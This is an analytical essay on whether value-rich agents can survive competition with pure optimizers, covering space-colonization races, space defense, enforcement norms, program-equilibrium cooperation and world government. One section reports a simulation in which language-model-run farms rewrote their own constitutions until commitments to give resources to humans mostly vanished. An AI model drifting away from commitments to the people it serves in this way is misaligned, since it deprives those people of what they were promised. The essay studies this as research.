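Selection also takes many generations to favor speed above everything else. In Hanson's model, colonists make many short hops. *Space races*, a paper on how to settle the universe quickly, contrasts this with a model of long-range colonization that has few generations and leaves most resources unused. The long-range model does not optimize for speed, however, and the paper allows that competition among the colonists could lead to different strategies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* also favors direct flights. It estimates that a civilization able to capture all the sun's energy could launch trillions of probes, hundreds for each galaxy, using about 0.1% of that energy over a few thousand years. A first wave launched this way would use very little of the commons.

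### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith's 2025 talk separates two problems that "burning the cosmic commons" can refer to. One is a race that leaves both sides worse off than necessary. Suppose a value-rich agent and an agent that wants only paperclips are competing for 100 galaxies, and either can burn 20 galaxies' worth of resources to go faster. If neither does, each gets 50. If only one does, it claims 80 and has 60 left after subtracting what it burned, while the other gets 20. If both do, they each claim 50 and have 30 left. Each does better by burning, whether or not the other burns, but both would prefer a binding agreement not to.

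An agreement to expand more slowly helps only if the parties can enforce it. Hanson warned in the email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that this would be difficult. Colonists without property rights already move at the fastest speed they can sustain. Catching a cheat who had slipped ahead would require going even faster, and the resources needed would grow roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead.

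The other problem is an agent that values expansion or consumption for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls a locust. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would regret the waste and might sign an agreement to prevent it. The locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it would gain nothing from a bargain, even with better technology for making promises.

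### When is burning a galaxy worthwhile?

A value-rich agent would also sometimes burn a galaxy to gain speed. If a billion galaxies lay ahead, and burning one made every later probe 1% faster, the agent could reach about 3% more space, or 30 million extra galaxies. Shulman accepts such trades early in the race because they increase the total that goes to good lives. The trades become less worthwhile as unclaimed territory runs out, and an agent that wanted to use the last galaxy would not burn it.

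A pure optimizer that wants as much as possible for itself would make nearly the same calculation. Only an agent that values speed or burning resources for its own sake would continue after the losses exceeded the gains. Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival's values to suit the argument is a little like cheating. He sees this as a reason for hope, since competition may never produce such an agent.

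The speed of light limits how much an agent can gain from faster probes, though perhaps not by enough to protect a slower rival. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that probes at 90% of light speed could reach 72% of the theoretical maximum volume, and probes at 99% could reach 97%. Going from 99% to 99.99% would take more than 11 times as much energy per kilogram and add only about 3% to the reachable volume. A value-rich agent with no rival would probably stop at 99%. But in the two-sided race, a rival that was 1% faster would confine it to a region 1,000 light-years across.

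The value-rich agent would then have to burn as much as the locust or lose nearly everything. It could avoid this choice if dust set a top speed for both sides that no amount of energy could raise. Such a limit is plausible because even tiny grains hit very hard at high speeds, but nobody knows what the limit is or how far extra shielding could raise it.

### Can settlers defend what they reach?

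A faster rival reaches empty systems first. If it can also seize occupied ones, value-rich agents may lose even the systems they settled first. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson assumed they would keep them, because a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need to cross the gap and take it. He was less sure about long-distance weapons, which might destroy an oasis without giving the attacker its resources.

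Millidge reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by imagining a war between two equally advanced civilizations, each in control of a galaxy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that also publishes research and interviews, later presented the argument in a video. It considers three weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would have to aim at where a target in the Milky Way will be 5 million years after the light it sees left. It could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not small habitats that change course at random.
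- **Fast projectiles** can steer towards a target as they approach. At 90% of light speed, however, they would give an alert defender over 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to push them off course.
- **Invasion fleets** must slow down when they arrive, which makes them easy to see. They would also be fighting an entrenched civilization with supply lines millions of years long.

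In each case the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain by conquest. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes much of the physics. It argues that an attacker would need a far wider laser array than Millidge supposed, because light spreads out as it travels. By the standard formula, an attacker firing near-infrared light from Andromeda at a spot 300 kilometers in radius would need an array about 100 million kilometers across, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the sun. The critique also argues that deflecting a heavy projectile would take much more energy than a gentle push provides. It still accepts that Millidge's conclusion is probably right, partly because weaker lasers make attack harder.

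A more serious objection is that Millidge assumed the two sides were equal. A civilization that had been growing for much longer might overwhelm a defender despite heavy losses. Value-rich agents could end up as the weaker side if they devoted resources to art while their rivals were still expanding into unclaimed territory.

Other writers disagree about whether the threat of retaliation would keep the peace. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that a first strike that leaves no survivors will always be much harder to prepare than an effective deterrent. *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence will fail in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, also finds that conflict in space favors whoever takes the initiative. That article covers rivalry between states, which can fight over satellites at short range, so it is weak evidence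 about galaxies millions of light-years apart. It may be more relevant to the start of a race, when both sides still share one solar system and neither has anywhere safe to retreat.

Defense might also require value-rich agents to live less efficiently. A structure that captures all of a star's light is a fixed target, so a cautious civilization might scatter its people among billions of moving habitats. Optimizers would face the same tradeoff, but a locust that did not care about surviving long could ignore it.

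### How much might locusts cost?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that space favors defense, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can keep others from taking them with little effort. The commenter concluded that leaving locusts completely unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The commenter mainly cited distance and gave no detailed model for the 80% figure.

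The step from 80% to 20% assumes that locusts would take everything if attack had the advantage and almost nothing if defense did. The second assumption is doubtful, because strong defense protects locusts too. If locusts reached half the territory first, value-rich agents could not take it back, and the expected loss would be 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. If locusts reached only a tenth first, the loss would be 28%. The 20% estimate therefore fits a future in which locusts are rare or slow to set out.

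The commenter's estimate left out vacuum decay, a possible collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter put the chance that an advanced agent could trigger it on purpose at perhaps 40%. Most agents would have no reason to try, because it wouldn't gain them territory in the ordinary sense. But according to another comment, even an agent with few resources might be able to do it, and guarding one's own galaxy would be no protection unless someone also prevented it everywhere else.

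## Can rivals enforce coexistence among themselves?

Without a central enforcer, rivals that agreed to hold back in a race for territory would have to enforce the agreement themselves (decentralized enforcement), for instance by refusing to trade with anyone who broke it.

People can enforce coexistence among themselves on a small scale. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures and irrigation water for generations under rules the users made and policed themselves. Bowles and Gintis's *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* cites laboratory experiments by Ostrom and others as evidence that many people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off.

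Punishment can uphold almost any rule (Boyd and Richerson, 1992, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*). *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the model behind this result, in which agents punish cheats and anyone who fails to punish cheats. Suppose obeying a rule uses 2 units, helping to punish uses 1, and a punished agent loses 5. Everyone then does better to obey and punish, whatever the rule is. The rule could require agents to spend a tenth of their income on music or forbid music entirely.

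Enforcement is much weaker if nobody punishes those who fail to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so agents who cooperate but don't punish can exploit them.

Punishment also tends to provoke retaliation. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, found that people outside the laboratory are often unwilling to harm offenders directly. They may instead withhold help, keep their distance or expel the offender. Refusing to trade is another of these milder forms of enforcement.

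### Why most trading rules unravel

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests whether such refusals could protect agents that give away part of what they produce. The agents are farmers who grow either barley or hops and need both to brew beer. In each round, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. Each sees the other's rules and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets a batch of beer and chooses how much to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farmers who invest more win more new farms, which inherit their rules.

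Giving beer to humans doesn't help a farm grow, so it affects competition the same way as spending the beer on music. Let *q* be the fraction of beer that a farmer gives away (Chassang calls it *s*).

Plain altruists give away a share *q* of their beer and trade with everyone, so a selfish farmer among them gets just as much beer and invests all of it. If *q* is 0.5, the selfish farmer expands twice as fast, and the altruists disappear.

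First-order enforcers also give away *q*, but they refuse to trade with anyone who does not give. A lone selfish farmer among them gets no beer. But nobody checks whether farmers apply this rule. A lax farmer, who gives to humans but trades with anyone, does as well as the enforcers, so lax farmers can become common by chance.

Selfish newcomers can then trade with the lax farmers. If a fraction *a* of the population is lax, a selfish newcomer invests an average of *a* batches per round, while everyone else invests 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.5, selfish farmers spread once more than half the population has stopped checking.

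A second-order rule against trading with lax farmers has the same weakness, because nobody checks whether farmers apply that rule either. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable. Farmers can drop the last rule without penalty, and then the one before it.

A recursive norm avoids this by making any weakening of the norm a violation. Farmers who follow it trade only with farmers who give to humans, restrict their own trade and hold this same norm. A lone lax farmer therefore loses every trading partner, just as a lone selfish farmer does, so rare invaders of either kind die out.

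### The tipping point

The recursive norm protects its followers only while they are common. Suppose selfish farmers make up a fraction *u* of the population and norm enforcers make up the rest. Enforcers trade only with each other, so selfish farmers can trade only with other selfish farmers. The average investment per round is

enforcers: (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*)

selfish farmers: *u*

The two are equal at

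*u* = (1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

The selfish farmers die out if their share of all farmers is below this tipping point, and the enforcers die out if it is above. With *q* = 0.5, the tipping point is one third. If 30% of farmers are selfish, each enforcer invests 0.35 batches and each selfish farmer invests 0.30. If 40% are selfish, each enforcer invests 0.30 and each selfish farmer invests 0.40.

| Fraction given away (*q*) | Selfish share at which enforcers start to lose |
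|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 17% |

This is positive frequency dependence, and as in other priority effects, whichever type is established keeps the other out. If enforcers with *q* = 0.5 make up 1% of the population, each invests 0.005 batches while each selfish farmer invests 0.99, so the enforcers fail the invasion criterion. The norm can preserve a value-rich majority by excluding optimizers rather than coexisting with them, but it does not let a value-rich minority recover.

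Even an established majority is at risk if farmers occasionally change type, because a run of luck can take selfish farmers past the tipping point. By Chassang's formulas, among ten farmers with *q* = 0.5, a single selfish farmer takes over from enforcers about once in 38 attempts, while a single enforcer takes over from selfish farmers about once in 19,700. If changes in each direction are equally likely and very rare, all ten farmers are selfish about 99.8% of the time. A larger population resists takeover for longer, but the imbalance grows. With 20 farmers, selfish takeovers are about 500,000 times as likely as takeovers by enforcers.

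### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang's remedy is a more flexible type, the pragmatic norm enforcer. When pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, they trade with everyone and give nothing away, like selfish farmers. Once they are a majority, they trade only with each other. They start giving only when their majority is large enough to sustain it, and they give more as the majority grows. With *q* = 0.5, they must make up at least two thirds of the population before they start giving. In one of Chassang's calculations, they started at 85% and gave the full half at 95%.

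Pragmatic enforcers therefore never grow more slowly than selfish farmers. When they make up 30% of the population, both types invest a full batch each. At 60%, pragmatic enforcers invest 0.6 batches each and selfish farmers invest 0.4. A single pragmatic enforcer takes over a selfish population of ten farms at least once in ten attempts on average, compared with once in 19,700 for a strict enforcer. If changes of type are rare and equally likely in both directions, all the farms are pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

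But until pragmatic enforcers reach a majority, they have no advantage, and their numbers rise or fall by chance. They also give nothing during that time, so humans would be no better off with a few of them than with none.

### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang also simulated 100 farms, each run by a language model that followed a short written constitution. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, which told them to return at least half their beer to humans. First-order enforcers also refused partners who did not commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners without selective trading rules like their own.

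The pragmatic enforcers were less extreme than in the theory. They gave half their beer if their trading partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the previous round.

Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chassang ran each constitution ten times. In every round 40 farms died, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won it. The model also revised every constitution after each round in light of recent results. For each farm, there was a 25% chance that the model would first rewrite one principle from scratch.

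| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share of their beer than first-order enforcers but hardly any more in total, because their refusals to trade reduced production. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but gave humans about 25% more beer.

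None of the constitutions lasted. The share given to humans fell to about 6% over the last 20 rounds for altruists, first-order enforcers and norm enforcers. The pragmatic enforcers' share also declined but stayed higher than the others' throughout.

No run started with any selfish farms, so the decline began when farms revised their own constitutions. The constitutions changed gradually. Many still mentioned humans late in the run, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. This value drift was probably more one-sided than assumed in the calculations, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly.

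Many farmers were still refusing trades at the end, when hardly any beer went to humans. Enforcement outlasted the giving it had protected, which fits Boyd and Richerson's point that enforcement can support any rule.

Chassang set the death and rewriting rates high to save computation, so the speed of the decline means little. The ranking of the four constitutions was the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In two single runs with another model, pragmatic enforcers again gave the most, but first-order enforcers gave more than norm enforcers in one of them.

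### Can a few enforcers get started?

Enforcement can sometimes spread even when enforcers are initially rare, if they coordinate. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) models groups of 18 in which agents first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too. When four agents punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would lose.

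When groups formed at random, rare punishers still died out, because they gave up resources to signal but seldom found enough allies. But rare punishers could spread if group members were slightly related, about as closely as people in human foraging bands. This required that cooperation produce four times what cooperators gave up and that no more than four punishers had to act together. The population then settled into a stable mixture of punishers and others. If cooperation produced only twice what cooperators gave up, rare punishers could not spread even among relatives.

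People can also learn to coordinate. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten students play a game in which punishment worked better when more players joined in. In one experiment, each group left written advice for the next, and over time the groups came to coordinate in punishing free-riders.

Value-rich agents could find allies easily, since an agent's copies could deal with each other. But Boyd et al.'s punishers spread because the cooperation they enforced made them richer, while Chassang stresses that giving to humans slows the whole group's growth. If a few norm enforcers always managed to trade with each other, they would no longer lack partners, but they would still invest only 1 − *q* each round while selfish farmers invested 1. To spread from small numbers, they would also have to enforce something that raised their output by more than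 their giving lowered their investment.

Competition between groups has a similar effect. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes a theory in which punishment makes behavior uniform within each group, and the groups with the most beneficial norms then spread. A group that required its members to spend on music would be at a disadvantage to one that required them to invest.

### When a boycott works

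A boycott works only if the optimizers want something the enforcers can withhold. In Chassang's game, no farmer can brew alone. Suppose selfish farmers learn to brew alone but get only a fraction *h* of a normal batch. A lone selfish farmer among enforcers then invests *h*, while the enforcers invest 1 − *q*. The boycott fails once *h* exceeds 1 − *q*, which is 0.5 when *q* = 0.5 and 0.9 when *q* = 0.1. Boycotts therefore protect light spenders much better than heavy spenders. Chassang also warns that agents cannot discipline each other if production becomes heavily concentrated.

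Optimizers that plan ahead might respond to a boycott by complying. Chassang's farmers follow their inherited rules, so a boycott can eliminate selfish farmers but cannot deter them. A pure optimizer surrounded by enforcers would see that it could invest half a batch if it gave the other half away, and almost nothing if it refused. If the enforcers judged it by its conduct, it would give half away and grow as fast as its value-rich neighbors, so the two kinds could coexist in fixed proportions.

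This is closer to coexistence than anything in Chassang's results, but it would be fragile. If the optimizers exceeded the tipping point, they could all stop giving at once, trade among themselves and outgrow everyone else. With *q* = 0.5, they would need just over a third of the population to do this.

Enforcers must also be able to tell who is following the rules. Chassang assumes that traders can see each other's constitutions. The AI company Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, but Chassang notes that outsiders may struggle to check that a model applies its constitution to every important decision. Such checks might also reveal trade secrets. Chassang suggests judging agents by their observed choices, which would be easier to verify. But an optimizer could then follow the rules until it was strong enough to stop following them.

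### A place in the winning alliance

Value-rich agents might also survive by joining forces with optimizers. In the "Detour" section of his 2004 essay, Bostrom considers what would happen if property rights failed and agents fought over resources. Shifting alliances would probably include both kinds of agent. He sees no reason to expect all the value-rich agents on one side and all the optimizers on the other.

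Advanced agents might be able to use mind-scanning and technology that controls motivation to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had. As war approached, rival alliances would bid for uncommitted agents. Some value-rich agents might get good terms from the eventual winner, and their permanent place in the alliance could then keep them safe.

The bargaining power of value-rich groups would depend on how close the contest was. Suppose two alliances hold 45% and 43% of all military strength, and a single value-rich group holds the remaining 12%. Whichever alliance the group joins will be the stronger, so it can ask for a great deal. If one alliance already holds 60%, it doesn't need the group. And if the 12% is split among twelve groups with 1% each, the larger alliance needs only six of them, so they may undercut each other.

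The commitment must also bind the optimizers. If value-rich agents promise never to leave an alliance, the other members can still rob them. Value-rich agents would need every member to give up the ability to attack them, and to do so before the alliance wins, while the other members still have a use for them.

Bostrom does not recommend this route. Even the winners would lose lives, resources and chances to collaborate, and value-rich agents on the losing side might get no protection. The argument also depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a significant assumption. He considers the victorious alliance a kind of singleton and would rather create one without the war.

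### Programs that can read each other

Software agents might commit themselves by showing each other their code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play one round of a cooperate-or-defect game like the earlier one between loyal agents and optimizers. Each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so nobody can exploit it. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does, would make the two defect against each other. Value-rich communities that demanded identical constitutions would have the same problem, because two of them could state the same values in different words and still boycott each other.

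Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, so they might seem to be stuck. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument in these steps:

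1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system that FairBot uses can prove it.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself.
4. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

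FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

Neither program has to care about the other, so a value-rich agent and an optimizer could make a deal this way. If both let FairBot decide whether to burn resources for speed in the earlier race for 100 galaxies, both would hold back. But each would have to be sure that the code it had read controlled the other's probes and would keep controlling them after launch. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and that finding the proofs might take too long to be practical.

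Being harmless would not be enough for such a deal. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. They compare this to a person with a cold, who feels no duty to help the virus spread in return for its staying mild. PrudentBot also defects against programs that always defect. It would therefore not cooperate with a value-rich agent that could not read its rivals' code or could not adjust its behavior to what it read.

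Open code also lets agents discriminate, because they can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. Optimizers could refuse to deal with any program that spent resources on music. Like community punishment, open code can support a rule against value-rich agents as easily as one that protects them.

Mutual inspection also does not settle how agents would divide what they gain by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, especially with more than two players. Their example is three agents that must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority accepts the same split. If two of the three were optimizers, they could agree to take half each and leave the value-rich agent with nothing.

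## Is a singleton required?

Rivals that enforce rules among themselves may settle on rules that leave value-rich agents with nothing. Bostrom argued that only a singleton can protect them for good, in roughly these steps:

1. Value-rich living uses resources that a competitor could put into growth.
2. Some agents will put everything into growth.
3. A state or alliance that favors its value-rich members over its optimizers becomes less productive than one that does not.
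4. States and alliances compete too, so the less productive ones shrink, collapse or drop the protection.
5. Value-rich agents are therefore safe only in an order that has no outside rivals.

Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if that helped them spread. He saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. The other steps are easier to question, but each of the first four can fail:

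| Step | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Value-rich living slows growth | Art and friendship earn back what they use, or agents can postpone them until the contest ends |
| Some agents will pursue only growth | Nobody creates or becomes such an agent, and no lineage drifts that way |
| Protection makes a group less productive | The protected agents supply something the group needs |
| Less productive groups lose | Groups can defend what they hold, live off different resources, or face conditions that change too fast for selection to act |

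### Competition between groups

The spread of farming shows how competition between groups can impose a way of life. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi calls this kind of result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

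The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, escaped this pressure because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Some still live by hunting and gathering. The sea gave them protection that Bostrom thought only a singleton could provide, though most of them lost it once ships improved.

Practices that hold a group back can also survive when selection is slow. A state that grows slightly more slowly than its rival may take decades to fall far behind, and a new technology may change which policies work best before then. Assadi suggests that this is why so many policies that seem disadvantageous survive today. If technology eventually stops changing, selection will have time to remove them.

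Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defense. If nothing else could prevent it, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are missing, must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get that minimum below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. An evolutionary future might still contain value-rich agents, since the term covers any outcome that competition imposes, good or bad.

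### What counts as a singleton?

Only one of Assadi's conditions is a world government, but Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that strong coordination can also count as one. A stable alliance of leading powers qualifies. So does a moral code whose followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, once it has spread so widely that everyone gains by joining. Even a world where all advanced cultures independently arrive at the same values would qualify.

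Chassang's recursive norm, under which farmers trade only with others who hold the same norm, closely resembles that moral code. If everyone followed the norm, it would protect value-rich agents without a central enforcer. But it would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so the example would support his claim.

On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and the displacement of value-rich agents is one of those problems. The claim that only a singleton can prevent it therefore comes close to saying that only a world able to solve such problems can solve this one. That is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to prefer a world state to a treaty or a boycott.

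Bostrom's claim could still be false, even on his broad definition of a singleton. Suppose a thousand independent powers each hold a star system that none of the others can profitably attack, and some of them spend heavily on music. No agency or shared code governs them all, so this is not a singleton. If the musical systems last, they are a counterexample to his claim. The only exception is if the systems are too far apart to affect each other at all, because he allows that many singletons could exist in separate parts of the universe.

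The border between a singleton and a group of cooperating powers is also unclear in practice. Assadi gives the example of the United States between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely bound the former colonies. It is hard to say whether they were one state or many.

### Enforcement without a world state

The argument is easier to assess as three separate questions: whether value-rich agents need any enforcement, whether that enforcement must cover every agent, and whether it must be central.

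Value-rich agents may not need a singleton if they live off sufficiently different resources from the optimizers or can defend what they own. In the niche model, they recover from rarity without help whenever *s* is below 1 − ρ. They need enforcement when optimizers can use all the resources they live on and can take those resources from them.

Enforcement does not have to cover everyone from the beginning. Suppose a coalition that protects value-rich agents holds 90% of the world's wealth and grows at 4% a year, while outsiders grow at 5%. The outsiders catch up after about 230 years. Until then the coalition is stronger and can use the time to bring them in, restrict their trade or secure the unclaimed territory. If it does none of these things, Bostrom's argument applies to it in full.

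Fin Moorhouse proposed such a coalition in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 conversation with Carlsmith. Moorhouse compared it to how most states make deals with each other but act together against a rogue state. Carlsmith found this plausible in theory. He added that one would expect rational powers able to make lasting commitments to strike a grand bargain giving each a share of the future. But he doubted that anyone could design a bargain that would last while technology was still changing.

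Enforcement doesn't always have to be central, either. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, organized their fishery in the 1970s. They limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved over by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers policed the system themselves, which was presumably easy, since anyone who found a boat in his spot knew who had broken the rule.

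Bargains between states are harder to enforce, partly because a bargain can shift the balance of power. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide a disputed territory 60–40 to avoid fighting. The stronger state can then use its new land to build a larger army and demand the rest.

Assadi discusses two possible remedies. Each state could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it broke the treaty. If the stronger state expected to gain 30 units from breaking the treaty, a deposit of 40 would deter it, provided it could not seize the deposit. Alternatively, the two sides could jointly build machines that enforce the treaty automatically.

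But one side might secretly tamper with the machines. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for writing harmless-looking programs that misbehave, asked entrants to sabotage software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program changed how much of the data the software analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A state could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

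### Bans and taxes

A singleton could use either bans or taxes to protect value-rich agents. Bostrom imagined a world where minds can rent mental modules, and a singleton there might forbid them from outsourcing their abilities. He considered this crude, because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many tasks. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their abilities together. Outsourcing would then continue wherever its benefits were greatest.

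He did not want to eliminate optimizers, since many would be harmless or even useful. The danger comes only from those that would shrink the niches where value-rich agents can live.

Bostrom answered a possible objection, that such policies prop up the unfit, by arguing that laws and institutions already help determine which types are fit. He also argued that winning a competition does not make the winner deserving. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

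Bostrom gave no tax rate, but the earlier niche model can provide one. As before, this is an illustration and not a published result. Let the tax take a fraction *t* of the growth that optimizers could achieve in an empty environment:

optimizers' growth rate = *g*(1 − *t*) − *a*(*N*ₒ + ρ*N*ᵥ)

The value-rich agents' equation stays the same. Optimizers on their own now settle at *N*ₒ = *g*(1 − *t*)/*a*. A few value-rich newcomers then grow at *g*(1 − *s*) − ρ*g*(1 − *t*), which is positive if

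*t* > 1 − (1 − *s*)/ρ

With a disadvantage of *s* = 0.2 and a niche overlap of ρ = 0.9, value-rich agents die out without a tax, but they can recover when rare if the tax is above about 11%. At complete overlap, the tax would have to exceed 20%, enough to cancel their whole disadvantage, so even this small difference in niche nearly halves the tax required.

The tax can also be too high for coexistence. Optimizers can recover from rarity only if *t* is below 1 − ρ(1 − *s*), which is 28% in this example. The long-run shares change quickly between the two limits:

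| Tax on optimizers' growth (*s* = 0.2, ρ = 0.9) | Value-rich share of the population |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 12% | 5% |
| 15% | 21% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 28% or more | 100% |

At complete overlap, the two limits meet at 20%. Optimizers take over if the tax is any lower, and value-rich agents take over if it is any higher. A government that wanted to keep both would have to raise the tax as optimizers spread and lower it as they declined.

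These figures leave out what the government does with the money. If it gives the revenue to value-rich agents, a much smaller tax is enough, because a few recipients share what many optimizers pay. At complete overlap, value-rich agents settle at a share of *t*/*s*, as long as *t* is below *s*. With *s* = 0.2, a tax of 2% supports a share of 10%. At that share, there are nine optimizers for every value-rich agent, so each value-rich agent receives 9 × 2% = 18% of an optimizer's potential growth. This raises its growth from 80% of the potential to 98%, the same as a taxed optimizer's.

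The subsidy creates negative frequency dependence by law. If value-rich agents become rarer, each one receives more, so their numbers recover. But a large payment per head gives optimizers a strong reason to pose as music lovers, and the government would have to detect the impostors.

One state among several would struggle to collect either kind of tax if optimizers could move to an untaxed neighbor. The collector must also be able to overrule those who pay. In the example with the 2% tax, optimizers make up 90% of the population and could abolish the tax if they controlled the government.

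### Tyranny and stagnation

An authority strong enough to tax every optimizer would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals may overtake it, and its reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of these corrections would work against a bad singleton.

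Rival states also make it hard for tyrannies to last. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime survives only if it can find successors who will continue it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose potential successors to outside influences that weaken their loyalty or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it could forbid all change without falling behind a rival.

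Technology might also solve the succession problem. Assadi points out that rulers who did not age would need no successors, and that AI systems could preserve a set of goals indefinitely and reset themselves if they drifted. A singleton that protected value-rich agents for millions of years would probably need such tools, but a tyranny could use them too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects that such technology could help the constitution of a global government last for an extremely long time.

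Even a well-meaning singleton might make a mistake permanent. Carlsmith told ForeCast that current morality is incoherent and poorly applied, so he would not want to lock it in. People have learned partly through competition between ideas and institutions, and a world that suppressed all competition would lose that way of correcting mistakes.

Carlsmith does not conclude that competition should continue unchecked. In his example, each kind of fish gives rise to a bigger kind that eats it. A middle-sized fish can be glad that this process produced it and still have good reason to stop it before a bigger kind appears. Carlsmith favors a balance between steering the future and leaving it open, but he does not think civilization has worked out the right balance.

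Avoiding a singleton would not necessarily keep the future open. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely outcomes could differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement. Independent settlers with strong defenses could lock in their values as firmly as a world government could, although one settler's mistake would not bind all the others.

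Critics of world government also expect it to perform badly. The Cato Institute argues that countries now compete for businesses and skilled workers, which limits taxes and rewards countries that find better policies. It also argues that almost any global policy would seriously harm some groups, because people and cultures differ so much.

*Will World Government Rot?* (Hanson, 2021) asks whether a system without competitors would slowly decay. As programmers add to a large piece of software, they link parts that were once separate, which makes later changes harder, and eventually its owners replace it. Legal codes become tangled similarly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. A world government might decay too, but nobody would be there to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether a simple government made of largely separate parts would avoid this.

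Decay would make a global tyranny less permanent, but it would also make any protection for value-rich agents less permanent. A world government that broke up after a million years would have suspended competition for only a small part of the future.

A government that worked well could be dangerous in another way. Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal to choose policies by betting on which ones will best achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might achieve both, preventing rivals from arising while a contented population shrank towards extinction.

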